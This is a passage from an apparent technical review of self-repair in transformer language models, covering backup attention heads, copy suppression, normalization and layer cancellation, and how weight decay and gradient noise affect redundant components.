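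Suppose only two next tokens are possible, each with probability ½. In the intact model, removing a backup lowers the first token's logit by 0.2, so v̄ is 0.1 and E is 0.01. After the primary heads are removed, removing the backup lowers that logit by 1, so E is 0.25 and the score is 0.24. A head whose removal lowers the logit by 1 in both cases scores zero, however important it is, as does a head whose removal changes nothing in either case.

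For GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues supplied the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads by score. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Their method scored 0.941, where guessing would score 0.5. The best standard method they tried on the intact model used gradients to estimate each head's importance and scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers scored 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the removal.

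The ranking isn't precise enough to identify all the backup heads. Its top eight include only four of the eight on Wang and colleagues' list, and its top 20 include six.

The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues tested 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When these sets were used as the primary set, the method scored about 0.40 on new prompts, slightly worse than guessing. A similarly severe disturbance elsewhere in the model therefore doesn't trigger the same heads.

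Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore drew up a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little to the answer. Three of them were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at finding all five, compared with 0.444 for removing heads one at a time. The two new heads, 11.1 and 11.6, also behaved like backups, so the original list may be incomplete.

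Some measurements on the intact model work nearly as well, provided they use more than the head's own importance. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96, though this requires knowing in advance what the backups do. Ranking them by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers scored 0.93. These results are consistent with Gong and colleagues' proof that a perfectly dormant backup can look irrelevant, because the proof concerns measurements made on one component at a time and real backups aren't perfectly dormant.

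With the name movers removed, holding the method's top eight heads at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.90. The drop was 0.57 for the eight listed backups and 0.27 for eight random heads. But holding eight heads chosen by the gradient method lowered it by 1.36, although none was on the backup list. Holding heads fixed also stops opposing heads from reducing their opposition, so a large drop doesn't show that the heads were backups.

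The method can also improve a circuit, which is a set of components that researchers think produces a behaviour. A good circuit should respond to damage as the whole model does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the model and a circuit without backups, and the resulting changes in the margin differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads the method ranked highest to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

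### Evidence from other tasks and models

Only GPT-2 small's name-moving circuit has a published list of backups to check against. To test the method more widely, Gong and colleagues removed each of several other primary sets of heads in GPT-2 small, then held each remaining head at its normal output to measure how much repair it carried. Heads with higher scores tended to carry more repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the relationship was weak. The average rank correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.20 for the name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, and only 0.03 for the heads that detect repeated tokens.

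The result for induction heads suggests that some later heads respond when induction heads are removed, which is some evidence against Rushing and Nanda's impression that nothing repairs them. But a correlation between rankings doesn't show how much performance the later heads restore.

Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models from six families, including Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with up to eight billion weights. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, which lets induction heads predict the second copy from the first. They removed the four strongest induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by their method. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones. The damage was 1.9 times as great in Pythia-160M and 22 times as great in Qwen2.5-7B.

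This is weaker evidence of compensation than the results in GPT-2 small. The ten extra heads might have been contributing to the prediction all along, without changing their outputs when the first four were removed. In three of the eight models, removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the ten that the method chose. Removing the heads chosen by the gradient method, which needs only the intact model, also did slightly more damage on average across the model families. The test shows that conditional co-ablation can find important groups of heads in many models, but not that those heads are backups.

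The amount of repair is also hard to compare across models. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports repair in Pythia, OPT and Llama models, but it doesn't remove the same amount of contribution from each, so its results don't show which family compensates most.

### Backup heads also do other work

When Rushing and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on a wider range of text, they found cases in which the backup name movers copied names with nothing removed. Wang and colleagues' label "backup", which suggests a head that is inactive until something fails, therefore describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence. On those sentences, the name movers, which are mostly in earlier layers, usually do the copying first.

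Rushing and Nanda also gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which has the same effect as removing every head and MLP between the two groups. The backups began to copy the name, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal. On the names task, something added to the stream between the two groups normally keeps the backups' contribution low.

Even on that task, the backups are somewhat active in the intact model. They attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do on average, and together they contribute 0.57 to the margin.

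The backup heads' importance on other text is harder to judge. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the backups together and measured how much the model's predictions on unrelated text changed. The KL divergence was 0.09, compared with 0.24 when they removed the name movers and eight random heads instead. The eleven heads therefore affect predictions outside the names task, though not by much on average, and the measurement doesn't separate the backups' effect from that of the name movers. The average could also hide a larger effect on passages where a name has to be copied.

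## What causes the compensation

When removing a head or layer lowers the answer's logit by less than expected, part of the difference comes from the arithmetic of normalization. Another part comes from later components that had been offsetting the removed component's effect and now do so less. Only the remainder is redundancy, in which later heads perform the removed component's function.

### Division by a smaller norm

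Because ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream, the final normalization divides by a smaller number, σ′, instead of σ. Rushing and Nanda worked out the effect for the simplest case, a head with nothing after it except this division. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original σ, then

Δlogit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit + (σ/σ′) · ΔDE

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the slightly magnified loss of the head's own contribution.

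Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 1 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−1) = −1.02. The logit therefore falls by 0.82 instead of 1, so self-repair is 0.18. If the head had supplied only 0.1, the same rescaling would have raised the logit by about 0.1. Removing a helpful head can therefore increase the right token's logit, as Rushing and Nanda saw when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M.

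The residual stream may shrink when a head is removed because components often write in similar directions. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, and adding an unrelated output in its place is unlikely to restore the length. The shrinkage should be greatest where the head has a high direct effect, because other components are then probably predicting the same token.

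Rescaling multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor. This makes the model more confident in whatever the remaining components predict, but it can't restore an answer that is no longer the top prediction.

Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30% for normalization is a share of the head's direct effect, although their paper also describes it in places as a share of self-repair. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was highest and divided the repair from normalization by that direct effect. They counted negative values as 0 and anything above 100% as 100%, then averaged. The two shares can be very different. If a head contributes 1 logit and later changes restore 0.6, of which normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization has restored 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

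The capping also affects how to interpret the average. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restores about 30% on every token, or everything on 30% of tokens and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise measurement.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They followed individual later neurons and measured how much of the change in a neuron's contribution could come from rescaling that neuron's own output. Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure counts the rescaling of everything in the stream, so the two results don't contradict each other.

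In the numerical example, rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit, which makes up for 20% of the missing head's direct effect. But if a later neuron lowers the same logit by 1 before the ablation and by only 0.5 afterward, rescaling explains none of that change, because rescaling alone would make the neuron lower the logit by 1.02.

The two studies also interfered with the models in different ways. Ahmad and colleagues changed a neuron's activation rather than deleting it. They moved it towards its value on a statement with the opposite answer, and sometimes far beyond that value, which can lengthen the residual stream vector. The 4.5% comes from one of the extreme settings, and the highest figure within the normal range of activations was 0.6%. They checked three of their four models and warn that the result doesn't carry over to deletion.

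### When a cancellation stops

In another example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, which leaves 0.3x. If x is 1, zero-ablating the early component removes its 1 and also the −0.7, because the later component no longer has anything to respond to. The logit falls by only 0.3, although the early component's direct effect was 1, so self-repair is 0.7 even though no other component has taken over its function.

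This compensation happens only if the later component responds to the early one. If both responded separately to the input, the later one would still subtract 0.7 after the early one was removed, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

The best-understood component of this kind is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's score in the Mary-and-John sentences. McDougall and colleagues found that it does much the same on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression.

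An ablation experiment tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. It kept only the head's attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and the part of the head's output that lowered those tokens' logits. The stripped-down head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions.

Copy suppression reduces the model's loss in ordinary use, so training can favor it even if nothing is ever damaged. One possible benefit is that it prevents overconfidence. Without the direct effect of head 10.7, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident overall to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues don't claim to know whether this benefit is why such heads form. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

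When the name movers are missing, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, suppress it less. This weaker suppression accounts for the 39% of self-repair that McDougall and colleagues attributed to the two heads.

The two suppressors can also stand in for each other. Once head 10.7 has lowered a token's score, head 11.10 has less to respond to, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress the token more. This is real redundancy, although the function the two heads share is suppressing an answer.

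Individual MLP neurons can also compensate by lowering the correct token's logit less. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the final MLP of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most, they picked out the neuron whose contribution to the correct token's logit had risen the most. This neuron usually lowered the logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole usually raised the logit, so measuring only the layer's total would have hidden the neuron's opposing effect.

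A few of these erasure neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron in the final layer restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the most responsive neurons vary from one text to another. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

These neurons don't fully explain the repair. About 40% of the neurons in the final MLP changed their contributions slightly, some up and some down, so the increases from the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. In Llama-7B, most of the top neurons weren't erasure neurons on average, so some of the repair there must work differently.

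### Taking over an unfinished job

The backup name movers don't fit this pattern, since they raise the right name's logit when the name movers are removed. To explain them, Rushing and Nanda used an older idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that the residual stream contains a draft of the final prediction and that many components each make the draft a little more accurate.

If so, several heads in successive layers might be able to do the same job. In the Mary-and-John sentences, an earlier component might write a signal that a name belongs in the gap. The first head able to respond copies the name, and its output also marks the job as done, so later heads do little. If a researcher ablates the first head, the signal remains and the next capable head responds to it. This process could compensate for damage even if no part of it exists for that purpose.

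Some of the evidence for this comes from the weights. McDougall and colleagues used them to calculate how a name mover's output would change the attention of later heads. They found that the backups attend less to a name that a name mover has copied, while the suppressors attend to it more. Removing the name movers should therefore make the backups copy more and the suppressors suppress less.

Rushing and Nanda also added a head's own output to the stream that the head reads. The more of its own output one head in GPT-2 medium received, the less it contributed to the prediction. We would expect this if the output includes a signal that the head's task is already done. However, other heads contributed more, which this hypothesis doesn't predict.

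The hypothesis also doesn't explain why induction heads and previous-token heads seem to go unrepaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some jobs may be so basic that particular heads always do them, and that others, such as S-inhibition, may be too complicated to repeat across layers.

It is also unclear what the "done" signal is. To test whether it is the copied name, McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that raises the correct name's logit, then passed the rest to later heads. Most of the backups hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to something else in the output.

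This kind of takeover is redundancy in the strict sense, because two heads can do the same job on the same input. But the later head may act first on other text, so it isn't necessarily spare capacity.

### A fixed gain instead of a switch

In their October 2026 preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of self-repair is the end of an existing cancellation. They claim that this cancellation was always proportional to the component's signal, so nothing switches on when the component is missing.

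Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers measured the margin between the logits for the right and wrong verdicts. In each model, one or two MLP neurons affected this margin far more than the others. Giving these "core" neurons the values they have on the partner statement reduced the margin by 53–57%.

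To vary the core's signal gradually, Ahmad and colleagues moved its activation along their scale from 1 (normal) through 0 (no true-or-false signal) to −1 (the partner's value). They call the position on this scale the dose, λ. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two and let Δ = a′ − a. Then

activation = m − (λ/2) · Δ

Zero ablation can put λ far outside the range from 1 to −1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, so that m is 5 and Δ is −2. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, which corresponds to λ = −5. This removes the signal for "true" and also moves the activation five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would, in the same direction.

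The researchers then measured how much a later part of the model contributed to the verdict at each dose. The contribution E is the amount by which the margin falls when they replace that part's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose. They fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and the gain γ measures how the contribution changes with that signal. The paper calls a part with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

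One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an own value of about −0.39 and a gain of about −0.40. Its contribution to the margin is its own value plus λ times its gain, where λ scales the core's signal. In the intact model (λ = 1), the contribution is −0.79, which lowers the margin for the right verdict. The contribution is −0.39 when the signal is removed (λ = 0) and about 0 when it is reversed (λ = −1). Removing the signal therefore raises the margin by 0.40, and an ordinary ablation study might count this as a repair even though the neuron still lowers the margin.

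Ahmad and colleagues looked for counterweights among neurons and other fixed directions whose weights strongly raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsehood. The core could influence 81 of these directions. The gain was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, and 52 of those were counterweights. They also tested GPT-2 small on the names task, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads they examined followed the line, all with negative gains. The copy-suppressing head 10.7 had the largest negative gain, about seven times the size of the next.

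The 68 directions are only indirect evidence for a straight line, because the test checked only whether the slope differed from zero. A better test used two intermediate doses left out when fitting the lines. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at these doses, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line did better, and so did joining the measurements on either side. The responses are therefore smooth and roughly proportional to the dose, which is evidence against a sharp switch but doesn't establish that they are exactly proportional.

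The weights also partly predicted how strongly a direction responded. Parts that read the stream along the direction in which the core writes tended to have larger gains, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 across the four models. The same responses appeared in the models before instruction training, so it didn't create them.

The weights don't change during a forward pass, so any response to a missing head is already built into them, even that of a backup that is otherwise dormant. The disagreement is about whether later parts of the network respond gradually or suddenly, and whether they were reducing the answer's score before the head was removed.

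On the first question, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues describe the heads in GPT-2 small as backups, but they also found that these heads responded steadily as the name movers grew weaker. The extra damage from removing both groups together doesn't settle the question, because it would also occur if the heads' contribution rose gradually.

The word "counterweight" can mislead because a negative gain shows only that a part contributes more as the core's signal weakens, not that it opposes the verdict. For example, one attention direction in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.30 and a gain of −0.08. It supports the right verdict with or without the core's signal, contributing 0.22 in the intact model and 0.30 when the signal is missing.

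The backups in GPT-2 small look more like this direction than like the neuron that opposed the verdict. They already supported the right name before Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and they supported it more strongly afterwards. A line with a negative slope can describe this increase as well as a release of opposition. The results from the seven heads are therefore evidence of a gradual response, but not evidence that the backups had opposed the right name.

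The dose scale could also miss one kind of take-over. The scale changes only what differs between two partner prompts, and in the names task the partners have the two names swapped. A signal that some name has already been copied would be common to both prompts, so it should remain at every dose, and a head that responds when this signal disappears would hardly react.

Head 10.6 may be an example. Its contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable increase. Their experiment also differed from Gong's in leaving the third name mover free to respond.

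The fixed-gain account explains suppressing heads and erasure neurons well. It may also explain some of the variation between studies, because different kinds of ablation disturb the model by different amounts. But it doesn't explain why a backup head writes the right name. The dormant-backup account does, because these heads can copy names but other heads usually do it first on this task. However, it doesn't explain neurons that oppose the right answer both before and after an ablation. Neither account explains why some heads get almost no repair, or why the later parts of a model sometimes overcorrect.

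Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task at a single answer position and chose the 81 directions for their connection to that task, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere. The result for GPT-2 small is somewhat fragile. When they refitted the lines without the measurements from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer passed the test for a nonzero gain, and one earlier head passed it even though the core can't influence that head.

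### Adjacent layers that cancel each other

If later parts of a model oppose earlier ones before any damage occurs, this should be visible in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) looks for it by comparing the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. The paper measures their cosine similarity, which is negative when two vectors point in partly opposite directions, and averages it over about 100,000 tokens.

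In five of the seven model families studied (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. At that similarity, the second of two equally long vectors cancels a fifth of the first. For comparison, two random vectors with 4,096 entries would rarely have a similarity below −0.05. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

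To check that the later layer was responding to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output. The later layer's opposition grew almost in proportion when they made the output larger and shrank when they made it smaller. When they removed the output completely, the later layer sometimes partly replaced it by writing in the same direction, most strongly near the start of the model.

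The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published checkpoints, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. It then became stronger and spread to more layers, even though weight decay was shrinking the weights throughout.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models were the two exceptions. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason, since GPT-2 and Phi-3 both apply it to the outputs of their attention heads and MLPs. They didn't test this by training otherwise identical models with and without dropout.

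One hypothesis for the opposition is that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses the surrounding text to remove the wrong ones. For example, at the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the one for millions. The paper that proposes this doesn't test it directly. Part of its evidence is that the next layer almost completely reverses some directions in the earlier layer's output while strengthening others.

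*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. One of these values first passes through a function that acts as a gate. The gate is closed when its input is negative, but the usual functions then return a small negative number instead of zero. SiLU, a common choice, has a minimum of about −0.28.

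A neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open slightly weakens the same direction when its gate is closed. Suppose the neuron's other reading is 1 and it writes along the same direction that it reads. If the gate's value is 2, the neuron adds 2 in that direction. If the gate is closed, with a value of −0.2, it subtracts 0.2.

In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, between 62% and 83% of the gates were closed at a typical token. Most neurons in the middle layers wrote at least partly along the direction they read. Together, an MLP's small subtractions canceled between 15% and 46% of an average direction in the stream. The amount varied widely between directions, and the MLPs strengthened some of them.

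This cancellation isn't specific to the previous layer's mistakes. In all ten models, the next MLP opposed the previous layer's output for the current token slightly less than it opposed that layer's output from a different token, which had no special relevance to the current one. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a similar pattern when they repeated the analysis of reversed and strengthened directions with the other token's output.

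They then removed the suspected cause, the gate's negative values, by gradually reducing them to zero while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The similarity between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 in a copy that had the same extra training with normal gates. Llama-3.2-1B changed in the same way. Both models became worse at predicting text, so the negative values may be useful, or the models may have needed longer to adjust to losing them.

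The account also explains the two exceptions differently. GPT-2's MLPs oppose the previous layer even though they have no gates, but the next layer writes even more in the same direction for other reasons. Phi-3-mini shows cancellation once the part of each layer's output common to all tokens is subtracted. Neither explanation involves dropout, although this doesn't rule out dropout as an influence during training.

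Removing a layer's output may contribute to self-repair because the next MLP no longer writes against that output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the next MLP's output along the missing direction increased by about a third of the missing output's size. This would happen for many directions, useful or not, even if no part of the model had a copy of the lost information. However, Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured this in the residual stream, so we don't know how much of it reaches the logit of the right answer.

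### How much of the compensation is redundancy

Researchers have measured enough of the parts to attempt an estimate only for the names task in GPT-2 small. In Gong and colleagues' figures, the eight backup heads supplied about half of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% to the suppressors, which leaves at most 61% for the backups and everything else. Strict redundancy therefore seems to account for roughly half of the compensation on this task, and most of the rest is a by-product of heads that lower the right name's score in the intact model.

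The share is probably lower in many other cases. In the Hydra study, reduced suppression by MLPs accounted for almost all of the repair at the layer where compensation was most predictable, but the study doesn't give a figure for the whole model.

Normalization and erasure neurons both contribute to compensation on ordinary text, but we don't know how much of it is left for take-over to explain. One way to find out would be to compare the sign of each later part's contribution before and after an ablation. A neuron that goes from −0.5 to −0.1 opposes the answer less, while a head that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 supports it more. Rushing and Nanda made this comparison for the most responsive neurons in a single MLP layer, but their totals for whole models don't separate reduced opposition from added support.

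## Whether gradient descent and weight decay preserve unused parts

Backup heads raise the question of how a part survives training if the loss seldom depends on it. Gradient descent alone would neither maintain such a part nor remove it. If a small change to a weight doesn't affect the model's predictions on any training text, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is zero, and each update leaves the weight unchanged. A weight that never affected the predictions would keep its random starting value.

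Weights can get stuck like this even when they would be useful. *Deep Weight Factorization* (Kolb, Weber and colleagues, 2025) trains networks in which each weight is a product of several factors. The gradient for each factor is multiplied by all the other factors. If ten factors all start at 0.1, each gradient is multiplied by 10⁻⁹, so the factors hardly move. Even without weight decay, some products in a ResNet-18 image classifier with ten factors per weight started near zero and stayed there, and accuracy suffered.

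### How fast an unused weight fades

Weight decay shrinks every weight whether or not the loss depends on it. In AdamW, a widely used form of gradient descent, each step makes the change

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate, and λ sets the strength of the decay. m and v are running averages of the weight's slope and squared slope, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For an unused weight, m is zero, so each step only multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ.

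*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ for language models. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, each step removes 0.003% of the weight. After 100,000 steps, the fraction left is

(1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

A neuron loses more of its function than this suggests, because it has one set of weights for reading the residual stream and another for writing to it. If both sets shrink to 5% of their original size, the neuron's contribution falls to roughly 0.25%.

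As *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) notes, engineers usually lower the learning rate during training but leave λ unchanged. Unused weights therefore shrink more slowly. If the learning rate falls steadily from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero over the same 100,000 steps, an unused weight keeps about 22% of its size.

Training for longer on more data need not make an unused weight fade further. *Power Lines* (2025) describes earlier work on image tasks, which found that the best timescale for weight decay, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow. An engineer who follows that rule uses weaker decay per step on a larger dataset, so an unused weight loses about the same share of its size in each pass.

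A backup that never acts on the training data should therefore mostly disappear, but a weight needs very little use to survive. AdamW divides the average slope (m) by the slope's typical size at a single step (√v), so even a weight with very small slopes can get substantial updates. These updates balance weight decay when m/√v averages λw. For a weight of 0.02 and a λ of 0.1, λw is 0.002, so the average slope has to be only 0.2% of the typical size.

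This helps explain how compensation can coexist with weight decay. *Straight to Zero* cites the Chinchilla paper as an example of a weight decay of 0.1, and the model in the Hydra study had the same training setup as Chinchilla. The Hydra model's later layers presumably kept their ability to compensate despite this decay, so the weights involved were probably useful on the training text.

The backups in GPT-2 small fit this explanation, since they sometimes copy names on other text even when nothing has been removed from the model. When Wang and colleagues examined the eight backups in the intact model, only four closely resembled the name movers. The other four seem to have other functions. Two attended equally to both names and copied them, one mainly copied the repeated name, and one seemed to track and copy the subjects of clauses.

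Normalization can also keep weight decay from weakening an unused part. If a layer's output goes straight into its own normalization step, shrinking that output to 5% of its original size also shrinks the divisor σ to 5%, so the result doesn't change. An unused layer of this kind could keep its full strength however small its weights became. A single head in an ordinary transformer doesn't have this protection, because the normalization divides the whole residual stream. If one head's output shrinks and the others' outputs don't, its share of the total shrinks too.

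### When weight decay favours copies

Weight decay also affects how a network performs a computation it needs to keep the loss low. It acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so we can compare the penalty for doing the computation once with the penalty for doing it twice.

Suppose a signal passes through a chain of L weights whose product is c. Kolb and colleagues prove that at a minimum all the weights in such a chain have the same size, which must be c^(1/L). The least possible cost of the chain is therefore

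L · c^(2/L)

Now suppose that a network can use several separate chains side by side, as long as their products sum to 1. The costs are:

| Weights per chain (L) | One chain | Two equal chains | Four equal chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 | 4.76 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 8 |

Weight decay favours splitting a signal across copies when each copy is a single weight, is neutral when each is a chain of two weights, and penalizes splitting when each chain has three or more. A three-weight chain that supplies half the signal needs weights of about 0.79 (the cube root of ½), so its squared weights sum to 1.89. Two such chains total 3.78, compared with 3 for a single full-strength chain.

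A simple MLP neuron, with one set of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights, is the neutral case. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) explains that in a network with one hidden layer, once each neuron's incoming weights are scaled to length 1, minimizing the weight decay penalty is equivalent to minimizing the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. Two identical neurons with outgoing weights of ½ each therefore have the same total penalty as one with an outgoing weight of 1.

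Gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream, are closer to a chain of three weights. By this reasoning, splitting such a neuron into two equal copies would increase its weight decay penalty by about 26%, at least when the gate is open wide enough to act almost linearly. An attention head also needs weights that determine where it attends. A second head would need its own full-size set of these weights, even if each head supplied only half of the output.

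For whole networks without nonlinear steps, Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs*, give the cost as

L · (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …)

where L is now the number of layers and each s is the strength of one of the distinct signals that the network passes from input to output. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) finds the same exponent for networks with ReLU neurons, where halving the strength of a function multiplies its cost by (½)^(2/L). Two entirely separate ReLU networks with three layers, each supplying half the output, would therefore also cost 26% more than one.

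But the neurons in a real network are rarely so separate. Consider a network with three layers of weights and two neurons in each of its two hidden layers. The input connects to both neurons of the first hidden layer with weights of 0.71, all four weights between the hidden layers are 0.5, and both neurons of the second hidden layer connect to the output with weights of 0.71. Each of the four paths from input to output has a product of 0.25, so they total 1. The squared weights sum to 3, the same as for a single chain of three weights of 1, even though each neuron now has a duplicate. So in deep networks, weight decay penalizes a second copy of a whole pathway, but not several neurons that carry the same signal between densely connected layers.

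A backup head in a later layer is an intermediate case. It may read the same signal as the primary head, so the network would duplicate only the last few links of the chain. The chain calculation also omits any benefit from averaging noisy copies, which could outweigh the extra weight decay penalty.

### Noise that makes neurons vanish or match

Training may not reach an arrangement with fewer parts, even if that arrangement has a lower weight decay penalty. Kolb and colleagues trained a small network in which each weight was the product of four factors, and found that weights disappeared only when the learning rate was large enough. With a low learning rate, the network did as well on new examples as one that had lost 99.4% of its weights, but it didn't become sparse.

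One reason may be gradient noise. Each step estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, so updates scatter around the true downhill direction, and a higher learning rate makes the scatter larger. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, showed that this noise can draw a network towards two kinds of state that training can't then leave:

- A neuron vanishes when all of its incoming and outgoing weights, and its constant term, reach zero. With most modern activation functions it then outputs nothing, and the slopes for all of its weights are zero.
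- Two neurons in the same layer match when their incoming and outgoing weights are identical. They receive identical updates from then on, so they stay identical.

To see how noise can pull a weight to zero, suppose each step multiplies the weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average weight over many runs grows. But one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in a typical run the weight shrinks towards zero. When a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all close to zero, the noise scales with the weights in a similar way, because the gradient for the incoming weights is multiplied by the outgoing weights, and vice versa.

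In the continuous version of this calculation, the loss makes a weight near zero grow at rate μ, while proportional noise of size ζ disturbs it. The weight collapses to zero when

ζ² > 2μ

This can happen even when zero is a local maximum of the training loss, so the network loses a neuron that would have reduced its error on the training examples.

Chen and colleagues looked for vanished and identical neurons in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They counted a neuron as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of the weights' size. After 100,000 steps or more, many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the independent fraction dropped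 sharply where the layers widened from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that the extra width was being lost to collapse.

They also varied how long the learning rate stayed high before they lowered it. Longer periods at the high rate left fewer independent neurons and gave better accuracy on new images, even though accuracy had already levelled off when the extra training began. Batch size had a less consistent effect, although the theory predicts that smaller batches should strengthen the collapse by adding noise.

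These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and Xu, who found no significant alignment of neurons when they made training noisy by using two examples at a time. The learning rate, the length of training and the starting weights may all matter, and the two studies measured alignment differently. Gradient noise evidently can produce duplicates but doesn't always do so.

Vanished neurons and matched neurons both leave spare capacity, but only matched neurons are redundant. Neither explains backup heads. Matched neurons must be interchangeable, so they must be in the same layer, and removing one does not change the other's output. A backup head in a later layer receives different inputs than the head it backs up, and its output changes when that head is removed. Chen and colleagues expect much of their theory to apply to transformers, but they experimented only on image classifiers.

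Noise and weight decay together can also remove a part permanently. In a chain of three equal weights, the gradient of the training loss on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. If all three weights halve, this gradient falls to a quarter of its size, but the shrinkage from weight decay falls only to a half. Below a certain weight size, weight decay is therefore always stronger than the gradient, and the chain can't grow back. A chain of two weights has no such threshold, because both effects fall by half.

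Wang and Jacot proved a related result for linear networks with at least three layers that are trained to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. If the decay is weak enough and the learning rate small enough, noise can make such a network jump to a solution with fewer distinct signals, but cannot make it jump back. In one example, a three-layer network learning a two-by-two matrix dropped its second signal after about 2,000 steps. They copied the network before and after the jump and trained the copies further with less noise. Only the copies made after the jump predicted the missing entry correctly.

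They warn that the wait for a jump can be "absurdly large", and that their proof relies on drawing the same few examples many times in a row. A layer can also lose distinct signals without losing copies, since every neuron in it could carry the one signal that remains. But if the threshold exists in larger networks, a separate backup pathway that had faded below it wouldn't return when the network needed it.

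### The case for flat minima

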